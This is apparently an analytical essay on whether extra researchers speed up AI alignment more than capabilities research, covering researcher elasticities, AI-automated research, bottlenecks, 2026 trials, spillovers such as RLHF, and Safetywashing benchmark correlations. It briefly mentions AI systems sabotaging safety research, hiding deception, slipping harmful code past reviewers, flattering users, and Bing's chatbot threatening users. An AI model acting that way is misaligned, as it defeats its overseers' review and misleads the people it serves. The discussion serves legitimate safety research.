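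Forethought gives several reasons why research can continue without much extra computing, and they also apply to alignment. Prompting, fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) and building tools around a model all take far less computing than training a new one. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments every year with the same amount of computing.

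It is less clear that small experiments can answer the questions that matter most for safety. A small model may be unable to deceive its users in any sophisticated way, so a method that keeps it honest may fail on a much more capable one. Researchers who study scheming may therefore need access to the most advanced models, even if they never train one. Running such a model is much cheaper than training it, but an outside group also needs the owner's permission and sometimes access to the model's internal workings.

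The elasticity probably varies more within alignment than one would guess from the averages. A hundred newcomers who can work with small or public models should add a good deal even on a modest budget. But if they all need to run large experiments on the most advanced models, and the computing power available for safety work doesn't grow, most of them will compete with existing alignment researchers for the same machines.

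## What AI researchers report and forecast

Economic history can't show whether the researcher elasticity λ is unusually low in alignment, but people who work in the field can say whether newcomers have seemed to help. Some doubt that they have, for reasons that differ from those in the economic literature.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, claims alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to a λ of 1. In Soares's experience, a skilled newcomer with their own vision starts working in a new direction without changing anyone else's speed. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early figures, didn't help each other, and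 the next few independent thinkers sped up neither of them. Soares thinks assistants and support staff might double the speed of a researcher leading their own programme. But he has tried several ways of getting more than one leader to work in the same direction, and all of them failed.

Soares doesn't think anyone is doing something wrong. The range of possible approaches is enormous, few people have an intuition that could guide them to a solution, and those who do rarely share the same one. He suspects that many sciences began this way, with later generations following whichever pioneer had found something good. He worries that this limits how much time additional researchers can save. If every approach took exactly 30 years to succeed, the field would need 30 years from when the first person started, however many others joined. He grants that real approaches take different amounts of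 time, so newcomers must shorten the expected wait at least a little.

How much added researchers shorten the time a field takes to reach its target depends on how widely the approaches differ. Suppose one alignment researcher in a hundred has an independent approach, and the field reaches its target when the fastest approach succeeds. A field of 1,000 then has ten approaches, and a hundred newcomers add an eleventh. In the table, all the approaches start together and take 30 years on average.

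| Time each approach takes | Expected wait with ten | Expected wait with eleven | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 0% |
| Anything from 20 to 40 years, equally likely | 21.8 years | 21.7 years | 0.7% |
| Roughly bell-shaped, mostly 19 to 41 years | 13.9 years | 13.5 years | 3.2% |
| The same chance of success at every moment | 3.0 years | 2.7 years | 10% |

(The third row uses a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 3.)

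If λ is 1 in capabilities research, a hundred newcomers speed it up by 0.2 percent. Alignment therefore keeps an advantage in every row except the first, though in the second row that advantage shrinks from fiftyfold to between three- and fourfold.

A newcomer adds even less when the existing approaches have a head start. If the ten existing approaches began ten years ago and each takes 20 to 40 years, a newcomer who starts today can't finish for at least 20 years. The chance that all ten are still unfinished by then is about one in a thousand, so the newcomer makes almost no difference and the proportional claim fails. In the last row of the table, head starts don't matter, because an approach that has been running for ten years is no closer to success than a new one. Alignment is probably in between. A lot of current work concerns large language models, which did not exist when the first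 alignment researchers began, so some of their head start has lost its value.

The better argument for having many approaches is that any of them can fail outright. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of leading to a solution, ten approaches give a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and eleven give 43 percent. The gain is smaller if the approaches share a mistaken assumption, since they would then tend to fail together.

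Soares is describing people who lead research programmes, and his argument applies best to conceptual work, where researchers are still working out what the problem is. It applies less to interpretability or red-teaming, where people use common tools and can build on a result soon after publication. Even in those areas, new ideas may take a generation to settle. One academic who agreed with Soares thought that an intellectually demanding field usually needs 30 to 40 years to mature, because young researchers first adopt the founders' views and only later learn to criticise them. He could not think of any field where people had managed to speed this up.

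### Numbers, insight and mentors

In 2013, people around MIRI were arguing about lone geniuses and large teams. One side held that a government could not build safe AI simply by assigning more people and computers to the problem. MIRI's director at the time thought this was true of safe AI but probably false of AI in general. He reasoned that evolution had produced intelligence without philosophical insight, so a big organisation might do the same with enough staff and computing power, and the result would be very hard to make safe. He hoped that a small group chosen for philosophical ability could build safe AI first. Someone else asked whether making the cruder kind of AI safe might be the less impossible task. Most alignment researchers now attempt roughly that.

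The director's view of capabilities has held up well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes most progress in AI as incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas that change the whole approach come years apart. Different researchers' contributions to this kind of work add up fairly easily. If contributions to conceptual alignment research don't, λ is higher in capabilities than in alignment, though a fiftyfold gap would still be extraordinary.

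A later argument was about whether to expand the alignment field, which then had only about 150 full-time technical researchers. Supporters of growth said the lack of progress was unsurprising because most important discoveries came after thousands of scientists had spent decades on a problem. They argued that more people would produce more research agendas, which would improve the chance that one of them was right. A sceptic replied that companies with a hard technical problem assign their best people to it rather than 10,000 people, and that large groups tend towards conformity. He thought that promising new agendas had become rarer over the previous five years even as the community grew.

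That observation has other explanations. The first researchers had to invent their own agendas, whereas newcomers could join an existing one. Researchers who had grown pessimistic about the problem may also have found every new idea unpromising. Supporters of growth added that 10,000 people spread over hundreds of organisations need not think alike. The sceptic's best reply was that a start-up can tell from its revenue whether it is succeeding, but alignment has no comparable measure, so a large field might pursue targets that have little to do with the problem. Both sides agreed that alignment could not yet make good use of 10,000 people.

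The sceptic also reported that senior researchers often complained about how newcomers affected their working environment, and that many of the people most likely to make progress were busy looking after the newcomers. This could make λ negative for a while. Suppose progress depends entirely on ten leaders, and a hundred newcomers take up a tenth of their time. The field loses the equivalent of one leader and slows by 10 percent. If one newcomer becomes a leader, that makes up for the loss, and once the others no longer need supervision, the field is 10 percent faster than before. On this view, the value of a recruitment drive depends almost entirely on whether it finds that one person and how long the rest need help.

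Training programmes can count how many of their graduates later work in alignment, but this can't settle the argument because the count leaves out the supervisors' lost time and includes graduates who took jobs that someone equally good would have filled. Vacancies would be more informative if one could separate them by seniority. If senior posts stayed empty while hundreds of people applied for each junior one, that would point to a shortage of mentors, which more beginners would not relieve for several years.

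Insiders can judge whether one research programme helps another, which no database of papers records. But Soares's claim rests on about five named researchers and a few failed experiments of his own. Most of the people who testify also have a stake in the answer. Leaders of organisations built around rare insight have reason to believe that adding researchers doesn't help, while people who recruit or train researchers have reason to believe that it does. General pessimism also affects the reports. One visitor to an AI safety retreat joked that the researchers there either thought most safety research was useless or thought all of it was. Those in the second group would say that newcomers add nothing, whatever the newcomers did.

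This testimony makes a very low λ for conceptual alignment research more plausible than the economic studies alone suggest. But it is too imprecise to distinguish a λ of 0.2, at which the proportional claim holds, from a λ of 0.02, at which it fails.

### When the added researchers are AI systems

The supply of researchers may soon stop depending on recruitment. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (cited in Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain so large a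 rise in six months.

The value of an extra human researcher in AI-assisted research depends on how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes two models. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether humans or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI systems, so total output depends on the product of human understanding and AI effort.

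The estimated effect of the hundred newcomers differs greatly between the two models. Suppose AI systems do as much alignment research as 50,000 people would. If human and AI work add up, a hundred people raise the total from 51,000 to 51,100, or 0.2 percent, the same percentage they would add to today's capabilities field. If the two multiply, those hundred people, who increase the number of human researchers by 10 percent, can still raise output by up to 10 percent.

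Capabilities research would also gain AI systems as researchers. If AI systems multiplied the effective size of both fields by the same factor, alignment would keep its fiftyfold advantage even in the additive model, although adding a hundred people would make little difference to either field. The relative size of the two fields would then depend on how companies divide their computing between safety and capabilities rather than on where people choose to work.

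The post favours the multiplicative model and concludes that what people learn about alignment now will be worth far more later. One reader's experience supports this, since he gets value from language models only on subjects he already almost understands. On other subjects, he can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. Another reader doubted that human supervision would be the bottleneck for long. He expected the main obstacle to be that companies could not safely use their most capable models for research, so he recommended working on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The author replied that nobody can say how safe a model is without the fundamental progress that researchers hope to get from that model.

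Anthropic's experience suggests that supervision is a real bottleneck, but one that can be eased. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review began to delay all other work. Anthropic now has Claude review every change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) provides a way to calculate how much such bottlenecks matter. It models research as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The speed of progress is an average of the output of all the tasks, and a parameter θ determines what kind of average. When θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so high output on one task can make up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which depends mostly on the slowest tasks. If research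 consisted of two equally important tasks that started at the same speed, and AI made one of them infinitely fast, the harmonic average would only double.

Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor earlier studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and estimated θ at about −1 in the median field. Their estimates came from variation in the people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines. As informal support, Jones notes that computers have made the arithmetic in economics faster by many orders of magnitude, but economists' understanding of the economy has not grown correspondingly faster.

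Suppose θ is −1 and machines currently account for a third of research spending. If AI takes over a share a of the tasks that people now do, and machines become infinitely good at all their tasks, progress per dollar speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − a) · ⅔]²

This gives a factor of 4 if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, 9 if it takes over half, and 225 if it takes over 90 percent. If AI could do 90 percent of human tasks in capabilities research but only half in alignment research, the limit on progress would be 25 times as high in capabilities as in alignment. The difference would come entirely from the tasks that people still had to do, such as deciding whether a result means what it seems to mean.

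The need for experiments could reduce that gap. The formula assumes that every machine becomes infinitely productive, including the computing clusters, but a large training run takes time however intelligent the AI is. In one of Jones's examples, AI becomes infinitely good at half of what machines do and takes over no human tasks. Progress then speeds up by only 44 percent. Capabilities research seems to need more computing than alignment research, so it may reach this limit sooner.

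### Which field will AI speed up first?

The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. It gives no dates for either.

Its author chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven features that should make research easier to speed up. He skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, and averaged his scores with those of three AI models, giving his own more weight. The table shows the average score in each field, calculated from the ten areas.

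| Feature | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for computing | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger that AI systems sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
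| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Tools that let models work as agents scored highest, at 7.35, followed by more efficient training and inference at 7.09. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. But other safety fields, including interpretability, control and tests for dangerous capabilities, scored higher than better algorithms for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), which scored only 5.37 because testing them takes so much computing.

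Most of the difference comes from feedback. Researchers trying to make training cheaper can see within hours or days whether a change worked, while those trying to make a model honest may be unable to tell honesty from well-hidden deception. Without feedback in the calculation, the two fields almost tie, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. They also almost tie if feedback is kept and the weight on computing is doubled. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a few weights that its author chose by judgement and says he is very unsure of. He spent about a week on the project, and his model leaves out how easily people can divide the work and where human bottlenecks would remain.

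The scores also can't show how long safety research would lag behind capabilities research. In the author's illustration, capabilities research reaches a tenfold speed-up in 2030 and alignment research in 2032, which would be very dangerous. The same scores would fit a lag of a few weeks. He acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time.

One critic argued that capabilities researchers will lose their quick feedback as AI improves. To find out whether a change has made an AI better at week-long tasks, they will have to let it work for weeks or find a quicker test that predicts the result. Much safety research can continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. The objection is strong because it concerns the more advanced systems that would produce a tenfold speed-up, while the scores mostly describe current research. It doesn't apply to efficiency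 research, which aims to get the same performance with fewer resources, and pre-training researchers can already test a model quickly by measuring how well it predicts text.

The same critic thought the forecast should separate two cases. Safety would fall far behind if AI systems secretly sabotaged safety research, but the two fields could advance together if they did not. The author replied that removing sabotage from the model would not change his conclusion. Without sabotage, his scores still put capabilities ahead, by 6.3 to 5.4.

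Other readers questioned his description of the work. One pointed out that some research benefits from a lot of mediocre output. Control researchers, for example, can use thousands of examples of an AI trying to slip harmful code past a reviewer, even if none of the attempts would fool an expert. Another noted that he had treated capabilities research as needing little taste or creativity, which holds only while researchers keep improving today's kind of language model. The author agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if the next big advance came from a different kind of system.

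*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the same problem, suggests a way to reduce the lag. It predicts that AI will do well at alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. People could then use a large amount of that research to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. The plan works only if the checkable research makes the conceptual research easier to evaluate.

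Forecasts of the overall pace of AI progress rarely distinguish small fields from large ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would triple in speed for a two-year period before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. When asked to assume that AI systems could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert gave 20.5 percent and the median superforecaster 18 percent. The survey was a small pilot, and the forecasters answered before the rapid gains of 2026.

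### What the 2026 trials found

Anthropic published the best-known trial on an alignment problem in April 2026. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to do. The trial measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the researchers could close. If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model gets 80 percent when trained on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A method that trains the strong model on the weak one's answers and gets 70 percent right closes half the gap.

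Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another. In the example with a 20-point gap, the two researchers would have reached about 65 percent and the agents more than 79 percent.

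This is impressive evidence that AI systems can do alignment research when given a clear score to improve. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A method can close nearly all of a measured gap and still be of limited use for the systems that matter, which is the difficulty with feedback that the forecast emphasises.

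*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement about experiments separately from coding. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed AI coder did the programming. Each model worked on eight new AI research problems, with up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip for each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem.

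The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needs about 17 hours on the chip to match what the expert achieves in 40. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which don't account for computing used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, without accelerating.

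Better judgement about experiments would be especially useful to alignment organisations that are short of computing, since they could learn more from each hour of chip time. But the eight problems provide little evidence about which field would gain more, because they range from choosing training data to making models resist malicious prompts, and the main results combine them all. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback, so the results probably overstate AI systems' abilities most in the parts of alignment research where success is hardest to recognise.

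In Anthropic's records, the comparison between models and researchers depends heavily on which cases are chosen. The company looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged that Anthropic's best model would have suggested a better next step in 64 percent of them. In 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

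### Measuring the two fields separately

Companies could record results separately for safety and capabilities to find out which field gains more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and development, and three of them allow this comparison most directly.

One measure is how well AI systems perform on tests of research skill. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so Chan and colleagues ask for more that resemble safety work, such as interpretability and red-teaming. Another measure comes from trials that give the same tasks to people alone, AI systems alone and mixed teams. These trials would show whether people still add anything, and therefore whether the additive or the multiplicative model is closer to the truth in each field. They are expensive because they need skilled participants,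 and their results depend on which tasks the organisers choose.

Staff surveys are the cheapest of the three. A company could ask its safety team and its pre-training team how much faster AI makes them and compare the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams a similar question, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company suspects that the true figure was lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If both teams exaggerate to the same degree, a comparison between them would be more reliable than the figure itself. Anthropic's published median combines all its research teams, so it can't be used to compare them.

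Even a modest difference in how much AI speeds up the two fields would outweigh most recruitment drives. Suppose AI makes capabilities research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, halving alignment's pace relative to capabilities. If λ is 0.5 and human and AI work multiply, alignment would need four times as many people to make up the loss. A field of 1,000 would need 3,000 more researchers, whereas adding 100 would speed it up by 4.9 percent.

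## How work in each field advances the other

Researchers in each field can also advance the other, though the comparison so far has credited each field's progress only to its own researchers and their AI tools. A capabilities researcher who makes a model better at following instructions may help alignment without meaning to, and an alignment researcher who makes a chatbot more obedient also makes it more useful. Both effects weaken the proportional claim. If outsiders already do some of alignment's work, more people contribute to the field than its headcount includes, so a newcomer adds a smaller percentage to it. If alignment work also advances capabilities, a newcomer to alignment speeds up both fields.

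### By-products in the worked example

The **inward spillover** (σ) is the fraction of an alignment researcher's contribution to alignment that an average capabilities researcher makes as a by-product. (Economists use the same letter for the elasticity of substitution, which is unrelated.) If σ is 0.02, fifty capabilities researchers together do as much for alignment as one alignment researcher. Alignment's effective size is then

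1,000 + σ × 50,000 = 2,000

and one more alignment researcher enlarges it by 0.05 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

| σ | Alignment's effective size | Share of alignment work done by capabilities researchers | Alignment speed-up from 100 newcomers (λ = 0.5) | Small field's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 4.9% | 50-fold |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 50% | 2.5% | 25-fold |
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 83% | 0.8% | 8-fold |

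Adding capabilities researchers still wouldn't help alignment catch up. If σ is 0.1, 100 more capabilities researchers would contribute as much to alignment as ten more alignment researchers. They would increase alignment's effective size by 0.17 percent, but would increase the size of the capabilities field by 0.2 percent.

The formula assumes that outside help replaces work alignment researchers would otherwise do themselves, so σ should not include help that makes all of them faster, newcomers included. A better coding assistant, for example, speeds up the field without shrinking the percentage that a hundred newcomers add.

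The **outward spillover** (τ) is the number of capabilities researchers it would take to advance capabilities as much as one average alignment researcher does as a by-product. If τ is 1, a hundred people who join alignment speed up capabilities as much as if they had joined capabilities instead. With a λ of 0.5, that is only 0.1 percent. If the elasticities are equal, an extra alignment researcher speeds up both fields in the same proportion only when τ equals the small field's advantage, which is 50, 25 or about 8 in the three rows of the table.

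An average τ of 50 is hard to believe, because 1,000 alignment researchers would then do as much for capabilities as all 50,000 capabilities researchers. At a τ of 8 they would do about a sixth as much, which is less far-fetched. So outward spillovers threaten the proportional claim mainly if inward spillovers are large too. (This rule holds the effective size of capabilities at 50,000. If existing alignment researchers have the same τ as the newcomer, their by-products enlarge capabilities as well, and the break-even value rises to 1/σ. That is 50 when σ is 0.02 and 10 when σ is 0.1, and when σ is zero no τ is high enough.)

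The average τ can be far from the typical τ. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 alignment researchers each have a τ of 0.1, while one invents a method worth 10,000 capabilities researchers. The average is then about 10. A hundred newcomers drawn from the same mix have about a 90 percent chance of including no such inventor, in which case they add the equivalent of ten capabilities researchers. A funder planning a big recruitment drive should still use the average, since the rare case accounts for nearly all of the expected effect. For a student choosing a topic, the kind of work that leads to such inventions matters more than the average.

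### Spillovers in medicine and industry

Nobody has measured σ or τ for AI, but economists have measured similar quantities elsewhere. The NIH, which funds medical research in the United States, has 27 institutes and centres, most of them responsible for a disease or a part of the body. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) asked how much of the benefit from an institute's grants goes to other diseases.

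Near an institute's funding cutoff, luck largely determines whether a research area, such as cell signalling in cancer, wins more grants than expected. Azoulay and colleagues used this chance variation to isolate the effect of funding. They linked grants to scientific articles, and then to company patents that cited those articles or closely related ones.

An extra $10 million in research funding produced about 1.4 more patents for the intended disease and 2.2 more for other diseases. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that at least half of the benefit falls outside the target area, because much medical research concerns processes that many diseases share. For example, the cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps researchers who work on ageing.

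That spillover is the total for all the other diseases. If the other 26 institutes shared the 2.2 patents equally, each would get about 6 percent as many as the intended one, and this share is a closer analogue of σ than the total is. A σ of 0.06 would give alignment an effective size of 4,000 and leave it with a 12.5-fold advantage. The medical figure may well be too high for AI, since diseases, through their shared biology, have more in common with each other than product development has with, say, detecting deception.

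Companies learn from one another's research too, though a rival's research can also draw customers away from them. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects and found that the gain from shared knowledge is much larger. Society's return on a company's research was at least twice the company's own return. Using data up to 2015, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, estimated society's return at 57.7 percent and the company's own at 13.6 percent.

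Their measure of what a company can learn from others has the same form as the formula for alignment's effective size. It adds up the research of all other companies, weighting each by how similar its patents are to the company's own. The weight is 1 if two companies divide their patents among technologies in the same proportions and 0 if they have no technology in common. If one company has half its patents in chips and half in software, and another patents only software, the weight between them is 0.71.

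On this reasoning, spillovers between the two AI fields should be substantial, because researchers in both work on the same kinds of model with much the same code, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how large. When Lucking and colleagues used changes in research tax credits to rule out coincidence, the link between a company's market value and its neighbours' research shrank by two-thirds, although the effect on productivity held up. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research benefits other firms less, because smaller firms tend to work in technological niches. If this also holds for research topics, an alignment specialist who works on something no company needs will have a low τ.

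### How much capabilities research helps alignment

In 2020, when the dedicated AI safety field had perhaps one or two hundred active researchers, effective altruists were debating how much it gained from research outside the field. One of them pointed out that roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and that some of their subjects were clearly relevant to safety. For example, transparency was central to six of the eleven alignment proposals compared in a recent review. He estimated that even if a unit of academic work was worth 80 percent less than a unit of dedicated work, academics contributed about as much to safety as the dedicated field, and possibly more.

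His method gives a way to think about σ, as the product of three fractions:

- the share of capabilities work that also bears on the safety of present systems;
- the share of that work which carries over to far more advanced systems;
- the value of such work relative to dedicated work.

If the three factors are 20, 50 and 20 percent, their product σ is 0.02. If the first two are 10 percent each, σ is 0.002. For σ to reach 0.1 with the third factor still at 20 percent (an 80 percent discount), half of all capabilities research would have to help align advanced AI, which seems much too high.

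The 2020 estimate itself implies a low σ. If about 90,000 academics contributed as much as one or two hundred dedicated researchers, σ was between 0.001 and 0.002, and 50,000 capabilities researchers would contribute as much as 50 to 100 alignment researchers. The estimate was intended as a lower bound and left out industry, so the true value could be several times higher. But outside help that doubles a field of 100 people adds only 10% to a field of 1,000, so the argument is much weaker now that the dedicated field has grown.

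Critics thought even this was too generous. One who works on alignment guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70 percent of the valuable work despite its tiny size, because the core problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. Another was unsure whether working without the right problem in mind loses 10 percent of the value or 98 percent. A third pointed to formal methods, which can prove that a program meets a specification but are of little use for alignment until somebody can write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us".

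A researcher who was putting AI systems into hospital radiology clinics said robustness was hardly neglected, because companies had strong commercial reasons to stop models failing on unfamiliar images. Research on explaining models was also growing fast, but he judged that more than 90 percent of it had very little value for understanding how models work internally. On this view, σ is high for some alignment topics and close to zero for others that sound similar.

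Part of the dispute is about who belongs to which field. An academic who works on preventing deception is an alignment researcher in this comparison, whatever their department. Including such people in the 1,000 and also raising σ because of their work counts them twice. As more academics take up safety deliberately, their contribution moves from σ to the headcount.

Capabilities researchers' most valuable contribution to alignment is now probably the models themselves. Anthropic's supervision trial could use Claude agents because other people had made Claude a capable programmer. If people still have to direct such agents and judge their results, this help multiplies what alignment researchers do, and the small field keeps its advantage. If the agents can work without people, the help has the same effect as a very large σ.

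### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented spillover from the small field to the large one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Researchers worried about advanced AI did much of the early work, and companies later adopted the method for building chatbots.

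Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he never expected it to be enough for very capable systems, since people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well. He wanted to test methods for helping them judge, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human. These methods all need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. RLHF was the simplest method of this kind, and he thought people would take its deeper flaws more seriously once it existed.

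RLHF was also commercially useful. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch. A critic called Oliver argued in reply to Christiano that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

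Christiano thought other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was free, had a convenient chat window and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. He expected a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have caused nearly the same sensation.

Two cases offer evidence about how much RLHF improves chatbots, but neither settles the question. In the first, OpenAI released a model trained to imitate highly rated answers, then a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One user who tried both found the successor far better at conversation, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. In the second case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that RLHF was what made a chatbot fit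 to sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

Part of Christiano's defence applies to any alignment research. Safety researchers are a small share of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and they work in an area where extra people bring diminishing returns. Their by-products are therefore likely to be a small part of total progress unless the details of a case show otherwise. Companies would also have developed RLHF once they needed it, so the early work only brought it forward.

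One reader replied to that last point that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the early research did neither harm nor good, and if they wouldn't have, it did a lot of harm. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, so one has to weigh the safety benefit of having RLHF early against the harm of having it early for products. This is a fair answer, but it makes the benefit depend on whether anyone used the extra time. By his own account, researchers used it less well than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in scale. He considers this the most convincing argument against the work's value, since researchers could have done something else while waiting for larger models.

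The two sides came closer to agreeing once they converted the investment into how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion of new money was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money went unusually directly into the race for more general AI.

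Those estimates imply rough values of τ. Christiano guesses that his own work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there. Speeding up a field of 50,000 by 0.3 percent takes about 300 extra researchers if λ is 0.5. The field was smaller then, which lowers the number. A τ of 300 is very large for one person, but averaged over 1,000 alignment researchers it adds only 0.3.

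The critic's estimate gives a higher average. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. If it was half, and powerful AI would otherwise have been five years away, RLHF brought it four to eight weeks closer. Achieving the same speedup would take 1,600 to 3,200 extra capabilities researchers, which gives an average τ of about 1.6 to 3.2. If RLHF accounts for all of ChatGPT's effect, the upper figure is nearly 7. That is still below the break-even value of 8 for a σ of 0.1, and far below the break-even values for lower σ. However, this estimate counts only RLHF, and other by-products would add to it.

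Adding up such estimates can also exaggerate the total. If two founders start a company that neither would have started alone, crediting each with the whole company counts it twice. Likewise, ChatGPT needed RLHF, but it also needed GPT-3.5, many chips and a decision to release it for free.

### Benchmarks that measure both fields

RLHF is a single case, and people chose to argue about it because it was so successful. Benchmarks allow a broader comparison. If models score higher on a safety benchmark whenever they become more capable, a researcher can raise the score through ordinary capabilities work.

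Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for such tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them into one capabilities score per model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and they regarded anything below 40 percent as low.

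| What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts (used in oversight research) | 89% |
| Recognising what people consider moral | 82% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two tests) | 62% and 79% |
| Stating confidence accurately (calibration error) | 20% |
| Lack of bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
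| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Not knowing facts useful for making weapons or cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with capabilities. They warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, a practice they called safetywashing. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate. For example, two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with capabilities of 20 percent and 95.5 percent on the same questions, because the second also rewards correct answers.

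The correlations are better evidence about σ than about τ. They show that larger and better-trained models do well on certain safety tests, so capabilities researchers solve those problems without trying. They don't show that improving a safety score makes models more capable. If a researcher compares two ways of making the same model more truthful, a correlation across different models doesn't show what that work does for capabilities. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers rarely keep holding the model fixed, because the easiest way to improve a popular score is to use a better model.

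The negative correlations mean that capabilities research can also create more work for alignment researchers. More capable chat models flattered users more and contained more knowledge about weapons. For problems like these, σ is in effect negative, and waiting for better models will not help.

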